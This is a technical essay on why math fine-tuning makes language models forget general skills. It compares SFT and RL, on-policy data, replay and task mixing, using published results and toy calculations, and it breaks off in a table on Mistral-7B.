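HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgment, so random guessing would score about 50. The SFT model's score of 2.3 therefore suggests that most of its responses contained no answer the grader could read. The base model and the RL model also scored below 50, so they probably had some trouble with the format too.

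The finished chat model Qwen3-14B offers a useful comparison, because users can turn its thinking mode on or off without changing its parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | Math SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Turning on thinking lowers Qwen3-14B's scores on these tests almost to those of the SFT model, even though it can't erase what the model knows. Much of the SFT model's apparent collapse therefore probably comes from writing long reasoning on tests that expect a short answer. But long reasoning can't be the only cause, because the SFT model trained without thinking also scored only 5.3 on CoQA and 3.3 on HaluEval, far below Qwen3-14B with thinking off. The scores don't show what the SFT model trained without thinking wrote instead.

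Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar data. They graded HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, and MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, by the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, so the format of its response didn't matter. After math SFT, Qwen3-14B-Base's score rose from 36.1 to 36.4 on HEAD-QA and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO. But its scores fell to zero on HaluEval and a set of science questions, where it had to write its answer.

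Joshi and colleagues saw a similar split after chemistry training, which again suggests that the model is choosing the wrong task more than losing knowledge. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because Huan and colleagues found that the MC-TACO score fell from 67.7 to 38.2 after similar supervised fine-tuning.

### A resignation email

A format failure can still ruin an answer for the user. In one of Huan and colleagues' tests, the model must write an email telling the user's boss that the user is quitting. It must first repeat the request word for word, and it must put the title in double angle brackets.

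The RL model repeated the request and wrote an ordinary resignation letter. The SFT model began with "Okay, so I need to write an email", which broke the rule about repeating the request first. It then mentioned that rule several times, discussed what a polite resignation should contain, and kept repeating the same points for more than 3,000 tokens. The reply breaks off without a finished email.

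The researchers checked how the base model would have ranked each token in these replies. The rank had changed for 158 tokens in the SFT model's reply and 14 in the RL model's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which suit a difficult math problem better than a letter. Averages are a fairer comparison than these counts, because the SFT reply was more than ten times as long. In a broader test, the average change in rank was 10.6 places for the SFT model trained without thinking and 0.98 for the RL model.

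Another measure, KL divergence, compares all of the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If p(w) is the fine-tuned model's probability for token w and q(w) is the parent's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the parent has a 5% chance of starting a reply with a calculation. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 10%, the divergence for that choice is about 0.02. At 28%, it is about 0.28.

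| Model | KL divergence on MATH500 | KL divergence on IFEval | IFEval value as a share of the MATH500 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without thinking | 0.372 | 0.283 | 76% |
| RL | 0.084 | 0.019 | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, is a rough measure of spillover. SFT changed the model's predictions on general requests about three-quarters as much as on math, while RL changed them mostly on math. Long reasoning is unlikely to explain this difference, since this SFT model learned from solutions without long reasoning.

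### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

The experiment does not show that RL itself caused the difference, because the two training runs differed in other ways. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and the RL model also trained on incorrect attempts, which the SFT data left out. They stopped SFT after one and a half passes through the data, which may have been near the model's worst point, since Ren and colleagues saw the same base model's general scores dip early in training and then recover.

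The 2025 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* credited RL. The abstract of the 2026 conference version instead calls on-policy fine-tuning "the key mechanism", whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. On this view, the important difference is that the RL model learned from its own solutions.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this idea by separately varying who wrote the training responses and whether the method also learned from wrong answers.

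| Method | Who wrote the responses | Learns from wrong answers | Change from the base model at equal task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes | Smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model being trained | No | Smaller |
| SimPO | An outside source | Yes | Larger |
| SFT | An outside source | No | Larger |

The key comparison is between SFT and 1–0 Reinforce, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and so amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but using the model's own responses reduced the change in KL divergence.

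Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its parent, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets after either SFT or RL. A developer could therefore get an early warning of forgetting by comparing the two models on math problems alone. This comparison wouldn't show whether the math model had started calculating in reply to questions about plays, so it can't replace tests on unrelated prompts.

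In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing SFT and RL on several tasks and model families. They found that RL's advantage came mainly from on-policy data, and less from how RL calculates its updates or from the penalty many RL methods impose for moving away from the parent model. Huan and colleagues had turned that penalty off, so it can't explain their result either.

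The training responses do not have to come from the latest version of the model. *Retaining by Doing* reports that responses collected at the start of each pass through the data can also reduce forgetting. This makes the method more practical, because a developer can generate a large batch of solutions at once and then run ordinary SFT on it.

On-policy data does not guarantee a good result, because the training signal also matters. Thinking Machines classifies training methods by where the responses come from and how much feedback they get. RL gives sparse feedback, often one score for a whole response, while distillation gives feedback on every token. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes the response and a copy of the model, usually with extra information in its prompt, provides the feedback.

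*Denser ≠ Better* found that a method of this kind, SDPO, caused much more forgetting than GRPO, even though both train on the model's own responses. A possible reason is that SDPO's feedback on every token can also teach the model a different way of writing, whereas GRPO's score for the final answer mostly doesn't affect the wording.

### Why a model's own solutions change it less

A short calculation shows how little a model has to change to learn from its own correct answers. Let p(y | x) be its probability of giving response y to problem x, and let s be the chance that its response is correct. If we discard the wrong responses, the correct ones that remain follow the distribution

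q(y | x) = p(y | x) / s

Every correct response is now more probable by the same factor, 1/s. The KL divergence between this target and the model is therefore

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y | x) · ln( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) = ln(1/s)

If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the divergence between its correct solutions and its usual responses is ln(1/0.6), about 0.51, for the whole response, regardless of length. With another model's solutions, the divergence adds up over tokens, so if the two models' predictions differ by an average of 0.1 per token, the total for a 1,000-token solution is 100.

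Filtering the model's own solutions for correctness also leaves many of its habits unchanged. Suppose the model begins 30% of its solutions with "Let's", and the opening makes no difference to how often they are correct. Then 30% of the correct solutions will also begin with "Let's", and training on them shouldn't make the model use the word more often. But if a larger model begins every solution with "Okay, so I need to", SFT on its solutions makes that opening go from rare to nearly certain. The SFT model's reply about the resignation email began with the same words.

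Ren's formula for how a training example affects other prompts includes, as one factor, the gap between the model's prediction and the training response. The model was already fairly likely to give its own responses, so this gap is usually small when it trains on them, and the effect on other prompts should be small too.

The protection weakens when a habit helps the model get the right answer. Imagine a model that writes out its calculations for 80% of math problems. It is right 70% of the time when it does so and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so it is right 60% of the time overall. Among its correct solutions, the share with written calculations is

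(0.8 × 0.7) / 0.6 = 93%

If the model learns to match this share and we repeat the process, the share rises to 98% in the second round and above 99% in the third. RL repeats this selection many times, so it can make a model calculate much more often on math problems. Some of that habit may spread to prompts the model treats as similar.

### When RL also causes forgetting

Cheng and colleagues found clear losses after RL. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on about 48,000 math problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. For SFT, they used 40,000 of Qwen3-32B's correct solutions.

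| Test | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
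| WildGuardTest (correct refusals) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL lowered Qwen's scores on following instructions, using tools and refusing harmful requests, although SFT lowered them much further. Huan and colleagues had found that RL on nearly the same problems slightly raised Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140 and graded some tests differently, but neither study shows which difference led to the opposite results. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the RL data, Qwen's coding improved, but its IFEval score fell further, to 56.7.

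The effects of RL also depended on the starting model. Qwen got worse at using tools but better on GPQA-Diamond, while Gemma did the opposite. A developer therefore can't predict what RL will do to one model from a good result with another.

Huan and colleagues' survey of published models had already included an example of forgetting after RL. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team trained, scored 59.8 on IFEval, compared with 83.8 for the model it was trained from.

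RL also made Qwen use a narrower range of solution methods. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions and grouped them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. In their strategy-selection model, RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT strengthens only the one in the demonstration. This would explain why RL usually does less harm, but a strategy that solves math problems can still be wrong for another prompt.

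*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared similar SFT and RL models on separate skills, such as calculating, recalling facts and checking for errors. RL kept these skills more balanced, while SFT often improved one or two and pushed others below their starting level. The two methods changed a similar proportion of the model's parameters, so that proportion doesn't explain the difference. Neither method's math training carried over strongly to non-reasoning tasks.

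### Solutions from another model family

SFT did broader damage to Gemma than to Qwen. Gemma's score fell on all 14 tests outside math, while Qwen's fell on 10 and rose on four. Gemma also gained less in math, and its MATH500 score fell slightly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the source of the solutions. The solutions came from a Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what Qwen3-14B-Base would have written than to what Gemma would have.

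That explanation fits the idea that unfamiliar responses cause more spillover, but the comparison is flawed because Gemma had already gone through instruction tuning and Qwen had not. Gemma's scores could therefore fall further on some tests. On IFEval, the drops were almost the same, 44.2 points for Qwen and 45.4 for Gemma. They differed more clearly in coding, planning and science. A better test would be to train Gemma on a larger Gemma model's solutions to the same problems.

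### Using the parent model's solutions for SFT

A developer who wants to keep using SFT can ask the parent model to solve each training problem several times, select the solutions with the right final answer, and train on those. This produces no solutions to train on for problems the parent never solves. Cheng and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B-Base found the right answer at least once in a given number of attempts.

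| Attempts per problem | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 15.7% |
| 16 | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| 1,024 | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Sixteen attempts per problem would provide solutions to most MATH500 problems but only about half of the harder AIME problems. Many more attempts would take more computation. They would also bring in more bad solutions, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model can sometimes reach the right one by luck.

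Solutions from a stronger model can also teach more math. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions raised Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME 2024 score from 14.3 to 63.0, while RL raised it to 33.1. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL scored slightly higher than SFT on the same test, 55.7 to 52.0, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

The method should work better on GSM8K, since its problems are much easier. A developer could discard the human-written solutions and keep only their final numbers to check the parent model's work. This would remove the double angle brackets and the four hash marks from the training data, unless the parent already used them. Every example would still be a math problem answered with a calculation, so the data wouldn't show the model how to answer a question about Hamlet.

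## How does adding other tasks to the training data prevent it?

Adding factual questions with ordinary answers penalizes a model for calculating in response to everything, which math-only training never does. Suppose one added example pairs the question "What is the capital of Peru?" with the answer "Lima". If a model that always calculates gives "Lima" a probability of one in a million, that example alone adds about 14 to the loss. The model could reduce this loss by calculating less often in response to every prompt, but that would raise its loss on word problems. To do well on both, it has to learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

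### The toy model with factual questions added

The toy model of math-only training had one number, u, that affected all prompts, plus a_m for math prompts and a_f for factual questions. Now let a share q of the training examples be factual questions that call for a direct answer. If p_m and p_f are the probabilities of treating a math prompt and a factual question as math, the loss is

L = −(1 − q) · log p_m − q · log(1 − p_f)

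and its gradient is

∂L/∂u = −(1 − q)(1 − p_m) + q · p_f

∂L/∂a_m = −(1 − q)(1 − p_m)

∂L/∂a_f = q · p_f

The added term, q · p_f, pushes both u and a_f down. The push is strong when the model treats many factual questions as math and weakens as the model stops doing so.

The calculation behind the table starts from the same values as before (u = 0, a_m = 0, a_f = −3) and follows the gradient in very small steps. The last three columns give the share of factual questions that the model treats as math.

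| Math prompts treated as math | Math only | 15 math examples per factual one | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| 99% | 33% | 14% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With 15 math examples for every example of another task, the failure at first grows almost as fast as it does with math alone. It peaks at 18%, when the model treats about 98% of math prompts as math, and then shrinks. With equal numbers of each, it peaks at about 7.5%.

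With math alone, u and a_m are both 2.3 when the model reaches 99% on math prompts. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, u is 1.0, a_m is 3.6 and a_f is −5.6, so the model relies mostly on what distinguishes the two kinds.

After the early rise, u nearly stops changing because the two terms in its gradient balance. Setting them equal gives

p_f ≈ [(1 − q) / q] · (1 − p_m)

With 15 math prompts for every factual question, the share of factual questions that the model treats as math is therefore about 15 times the share of math prompts that it doesn't. Making factual questions a smaller share of the training data delays the recovery but doesn't prevent it.

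A few factual questions can have a large effect because math prompts hardly influence training once the model handles them well. When a model trained only on math treats 99.99% of math prompts as math, it also treats 83% of factual questions as math. At that point, one factual question would push u down as hard as about 8,300 math prompts push it up.

The toy model is too optimistic in one way, because it treats all factual questions as identical. In the theorem from Cheng and colleagues, each training example counts according to its overlap with the new prompt. If the data contain 15 word problems for every factual question, the model still ends up calculating unless the factual questions overlap with the Hamlet question more than 15 times as much, on average, as the word problems do. According to the theorem, then, the share of factual questions in the data affects the final outcome for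 new questions as well as how soon the model recovers.

Some kinds of prompt, such as requests for poems, may still be missing from the data. Suppose poem requests have their own number, which stays at −3. With equal numbers of math and factual examples, u levels off near 1.0, and the model treats 12% of poem requests as math. With 15 math examples for each factual one, u levels off near 1.9, and the model treats 25% of them as math. With math alone, u keeps rising. Adding one task should therefore give missing tasks some protection, but much less than the added task gets.

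### Math mixed with sentence pairs

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) tested several ratios of math to non-math examples on Flan-T5-Base, an instruction-tuned model with 250 million parameters. The math examples were equations from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c". The other task came from MultiNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each dataset had 392,702 training examples, and each mixed run went through all the math examples three times.

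| Training data | Share of sentence pairs | Math accuracy | Sentence-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Math only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Sentence pairs only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Most of the damage from math-only training came early. Sentence-pair accuracy fell from 81% to below 40% in the first 1,000 steps, before the model had seen every math example once. Every run that mixed in other tasks kept this accuracy above the parent model's level, with almost no loss in math.

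A score of 16.5% is too low for random guessing, which would score about 33% with three labels. The math-only model had probably stopped giving a label in many cases, and may have given numbers instead. This is an inference, because Reynolds shows none of the model's outputs, and a model that regularly confused two of the labels could also score below chance. But the inference fits the results for mT5, which scored zero on True/False tasks after training on answers from A to D.

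The experiment doesn't show that mixing protects general abilities, because the task in the mix was also the task in the test. All four mixed runs beat the parent model on sentence pairs, as we would expect after so much training on them. Every sentence-pair prompt also began with "mnli premise:", which made the two tasks easy to tell apart. A model that gives a label when the prompt starts with "mnli" and otherwise solves an equation could do well on both tasks but would still fail on the Hamlet question.

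Even at 15:1, where sentence pairs made up the smallest share of the data (6.2%), the model saw about 26,000 of them in each pass through the math data. That is more than three times the number of examples in GSM8K's training set. We can't tell whether 6.2% of a much smaller dataset would have worked as well.

The evidence that mixing didn't hurt math is also weak. All the runs that included math reached about 12%, which Reynolds suggests may be the most this small model can manage. A 780-million-parameter version reached 90.8% after math-only training on a larger set of the same kind of equations. A model with that much more to gain from math training might also lose more when other data are mixed in. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences between ratios may be due to chance.

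### Web text and the shared shift

One experiment gives some evidence that adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the part of fine-tuning that affects all prompts alike. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. They measured the constant shift in the models' activations, which plays a similar role to u.

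Adding 4,000 web texts, one for every ten false-fact documents, greatly weakened the traces of the training topic in this shift. When the researchers amplified the shift in models trained with 80,000 web texts, the models' writing was hardly more similar to the training documents than usual. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, some topic-related words remained detectable at every ratio.

Adding only 4,000 web texts to the training data for Llama 3.2 1B reduced the traces to the level of the untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models showed the same trade-off to a much smaller degree. The shift helps the model learn the training data, so weakening it can make the model learn that data less well. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened the shift and the learning of the false facts.

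This test shares a weakness with the sentence-pair experiment. The researchers measured the shift on general web text, the same kind of text they had added to the training data. They also measured it in activations, so we can't tell from the result how often a math model would stop answering factual questions with calculations.

### Replaying earlier data

Developers often mix in data similar to those from an earlier stage of training, a method known as replay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defense against forgetting. If the replayed data are broad enough, developers don't have to guess which abilities are at risk.

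Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay is needed to stop a model from getting worse at predicting its pretraining text. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. One was DeepMind Mathematics, the source of the equations in Reynolds's experiment. If p is the share of pretraining text in the mix, the loss is

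L_mix = (1 − p) · L_fine-tuning + p · L_pretraining

This has the same form as the toy model's loss. The researchers found that the increase in pretraining loss after fine-tuning closely followed

increase = A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. B measures how much replay helps. For DeepMind Mathematics, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so replacing 1% of the data with pretraining text makes the first term about 28 times smaller. For Wikipedia, whose text is much closer to the pretraining data, it only halves that term. E is about 0.06 or less, and replay doesn't reduce it.

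So 1% was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, with little effect on how well the models learned the new text. In one run, 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. But these models were predicting documents, and a chat model could keep its ability to predict web pages while still responding to every user with a calculation. If the model has learned to calculate whenever it sees the chat template, training on web text without that template may do little to change this.

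Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on a small amount of math text. When they mixed in the best share of web text, the models predicted new math text as well as they would have with about 1.5 times as much math data and no replay. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate the web, mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. They suggest that replay limits overfitting when examples of the new task are scarce.

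### When the old data are unavailable

Few developers publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first tested this on a tiny model that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time the model learned a new one. The model kept all its earlier skills when, before each new stage, the researchers had it generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed them into the training data.

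They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For replay, they had the original model generate text given only the marker that begins a document. They also tried real text from another model's pretraining data, since Llama's pretraining data was not public.

Ordinary training on the other model's text caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest this happened because Llama had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog. Text from either source prevented almost all of the forgetting when it was used with a KL penalty, which only discourages changes to the model's predictions on the replayed text. But the researchers measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests, which can miss over-application.

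Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none left. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and any later improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. A similar model with much less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

### Replaying the parent model's answers

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) come closer to measuring over-application in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on questions about either biomedical research or energy and engineering. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, all in lowercase, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

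The researchers compared several ways to prevent this. In their main method, the parent model answers 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. They then mix these answers into the training data, one for every new question. The instructions cover math, code, translation, academic tasks and following detailed requests.

| What the model replays | Average decline on five general tests | Median response length on IFEval, compared with the parent |
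|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 points | 11% |
| Text the parent generated without a prompt | 9.2 points | 62% |
| General instructions with answers from a public dataset | 7.5 points | 74% |
| The same instructions with the parent's answers | 3.1 points | 82% |
| The same, matching all of the parent's token probabilities | 2.4 points | 85% |

The models learned about the same number of new facts in all five cases. Adding the KL penalty to the new questions, with no general instructions, barely helped, and the average decline was still 20.6 points. Those questions all call for short factual answers, so preserving the model's predictions on them does little to preserve how it writes letters or code.

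Replaying the parent model's own answers caused less than half as much decline as replaying the dataset's answers to the same instructions. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar responses change a model more. But the model can still learn from the dataset's answers that not every prompt calls for a short fact.

The general tests covered much the same abilities as the replayed instructions. Shi and colleagues say they did not test abilities missing from the replay data, such as safe behavior or the use of long documents. Replay clearly protects the kinds of answers it includes, but the evidence that it protects other kinds is much weaker.

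### How large a share is enough?

The studies support shares from 1% to more than half, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Model size | Other data in the mix | What the other data preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | 1% pretraining text | Prediction of pretraining text |
| Reynolds | 250 million | 6.2% sentence pairs | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
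| Shi and colleagues | 3 to 4 billion | 50% general instructions | Scores on five general tests |

The first of these shares may be a proven minimum for its setting, but the others are not, because Reynolds didn't test a ratio above 15:1 and Shi and colleagues didn't look for the smallest share that works.

The proportion of replay also depends on how we measure it. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, replay made up half of the examples but roughly nine-tenths of the response tokens, because the general answers were much longer. The researchers gave each replayed example only a quarter of the weight of a new one, so replay had about a fifth of the total weight in the loss. A developer who copied the 50% figure without the weighting would give replay much more weight than it had in the experiment.

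The necessary share of general data also depends on what the model is learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) mixed general data into training that would otherwise make Qwen2.5 models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With one dataset, 1% general data kept the rate of harmful answers to about 1%. With another, the rate was about 30% with 1% general data, 3% with 5% and 1% with 20%.

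There is less direct evidence for large models. Jupiter-N is a 120-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) reports that on-policy examples made up 22% of the training samples. The model's IFEval score stayed at 90.2% with extended reasoning and rose from 79.9% to 81.0% without it. But Drayson chose the mix through trials on a 4-billion-parameter model and doesn't report a 120-billion-parameter run without replay. The training also changed only a small set of added parameters, which alone may have limited the damage. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needed 22% on-policy examples to maintain its score.

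Some developers use a much larger replay share. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 83% of the data was general examples and 17% was medical questions. If the amount of new data stays fixed, a replay share of ρ multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − ρ). A 5% share adds about 5% to the training, a 50% share doubles it, and an 83% share makes it almost six times as long.

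Searching for the best share of general examples can take more compute than the final training run. *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that developers often have to repeat the search for each new subject. Trying every ratio from one to 15 general examples per new example would require processing 135 times the data in the new dataset. Searching with a small model takes less compute, but *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns, in a discussion of pretraining mixes, that the best ratio can change with model size and the length of training.

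For a math model, a reasonable first trial would be to make 5% to 10% of the training data ordinary questions with the parent model's own answers, then increase that share if calculations still appear where they shouldn't. The toy model gives another reason to test unrelated prompts throughout the run, because at 15:1 the failure was worst when the math results already looked good.

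## Which other tasks does the mix need, and how many kinds?

Suppose 10% of a math model's training examples are not math. They could all ask for capital cities, or they could include requests for summaries, translations and advice, which would add variety without changing the share of math. Users will ask for things the developer never thought to include, so it matters whether a varied mix also keeps the model from treating tasks missing from the mix as math.

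In the toy model, it does. With equal numbers of math prompts and factual questions, the toy model still treated 12% of poem requests as math, because the data contained no poem requests. Now suppose the non-math half of the data covers K kinds of task instead of one. Each kind has its own number, a_k, which starts at −3, and p_k is the probability of treating a prompt of that kind as math. All the kinds behave alike, so the gradient is

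∂L/∂u = −½(1 − p_m) + ½ · p_k

∂L/∂a_k = p_k / (2K)

If the non-math examples are split evenly among K kinds of task, each kind gets only 1/K of them, so the number specific to that kind changes K times more slowly. More of the correction therefore has to come from u, which affects every prompt, including poem requests.

| Kinds of non-math task in the data | Poem requests treated as math when the model reaches 99% on math prompts | The same, at 99.9% |
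|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.5% |

Adding more kinds of task does little harm to the tasks already in the mix. With ten kinds, the model at worst treats about 10% of their prompts as math, compared with 7.5% with only one kind. However, this calculation assumes that all prompts share u to the same degree. The mix would protect a missing task less if its prompts looked much more like word problems than those of other tasks.

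### Training on many tasks to handle new ones

Researchers originally developed instruction tuning to improve models' performance on tasks outside their training data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on 62 datasets, which they sorted into 12 clusters such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test the model on one cluster, they trained a version without that cluster's data. The fine-tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. In a separate test with three clusters held out, average scores on those clusters generally rose as the number of training clusters increased from one to seven.

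A few weeks later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks T0 had not trained on. Contributors had written many differently worded prompts for the training datasets. Training on more wordings per dataset raised the median score and made the results depend less on the phrasing of test prompts. But the researchers scored these tests by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so they couldn't detect whether a model would give the wrong kind of answer.

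In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) let their models write answers freely. They used up to 757 of their collection's 1,616 tasks for training in English. Each time they doubled the number of training tasks, scores on new tasks rose by about the same amount. Using more than 64 examples per task didn't improve scores further. This suggests that a developer with room for 6,400 extra examples should prefer 100 tasks with 64 examples each to one task with 6,400.

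Training on a variety of tasks doesn't always help a model with tasks left out of the mix, though. When Wei and colleagues trained models on about 40 tasks, those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at the held-out tasks. The researchers suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. But this doesn't happen to all small models. Wang and colleagues found that T5-large, with fewer than a billion parameters, scored 48.0 on new tasks after instruction tuning, while an 11-billion-parameter T5 without it scored 30.2.

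In the same study, however, T0 scored 32.3 on the new collection's test tasks, barely better than the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts differed too much in style from those in T0's training data. If so, a mix with many tasks can still leave a model unprepared for prompts in an unfamiliar style.

### Rewriting strings

The effect of variety is hard to isolate with language datasets because they also differ in subject, length and quality. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this problem with an artificial task. The model receives a rule and a string of letters, and it must replace the first match for the rule. For example, given the rule iss → art and the string "mississippi", it should change the first "iss" to "art" and leave the second one alone, producing "martissippi".

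The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one million examples and varied only how many rules those examples covered. Each rule had 10,000 examples when there were 100 rules, and 10 when there were 100,000. They then tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, no matter how many examples they had of each, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. Plausibly, a model can learn a separate response to each of 100 rules, much as the toy model can handle one extra task by adjusting a_f, but with thousands of rules it is easier to learn the operation they share.

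With 10,000 rules or more, the models still generalized when a few rules supplied most of the examples. With 1,000, accuracy fell steeply as the examples were spread less evenly among the rules, probably because many rules then had too few examples to help. By analogy, a training mix could be mostly math without harm if it also contained a great many other tasks.

Having many rules wasn't enough by itself. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) describes models trained only on rules with very regular patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) and mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). A model trained on one kind of pattern failed on less regular rules, and so did a model trained on both repeated letters and repeated sequences. Models trained on all three kinds failed with 500 rules but did well with 5,000.

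We shouldn't conclude that a language model needs 400 other tasks, or three kinds of them. The string models started with no knowledge, whereas a pretrained language model has already seen many questions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on GSM8K alone, and the models still answered most other questions in prose. Every string rule involves the same operation, so 1,000 rules are more like 1,000 translation requests than 1,000 kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out language and earlier knowledge.

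The experiment also differs slightly from math fine-tuning, because it tests when a model learns to do new tasks. An instruction-tuned model can already answer a question about Hamlet before math fine-tuning and only has to keep that ability. For math fine-tuning too, though, thousands more examples of the same few tasks are probably a poor substitute for more kinds of tasks.

### Does it work with a pretrained model?

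In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) came closer to real fine-tuning by training Mistral-7B, a pretrained language model, to apply algebra rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). Given (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², the model has to recognize that a is 2x + 5 and b is 3y − 6, then rewrite the expression as a product. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more rules again made the model better at applying new ones.

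They also simulated a specialist, a model that only has to be good at one set of rules. They tested it on those rules in more complicated expressions than the training data had. Replacing some of the specialist examples with examples of other rules improved accuracy up to a point, after which replacing more lowered it.

Another experiment with Mistral-7B is more relevant to someone building a math model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems, and replaced part of that data with general instructions from either OpenOrca or Alpaca.

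| Training examples | IFEval | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |
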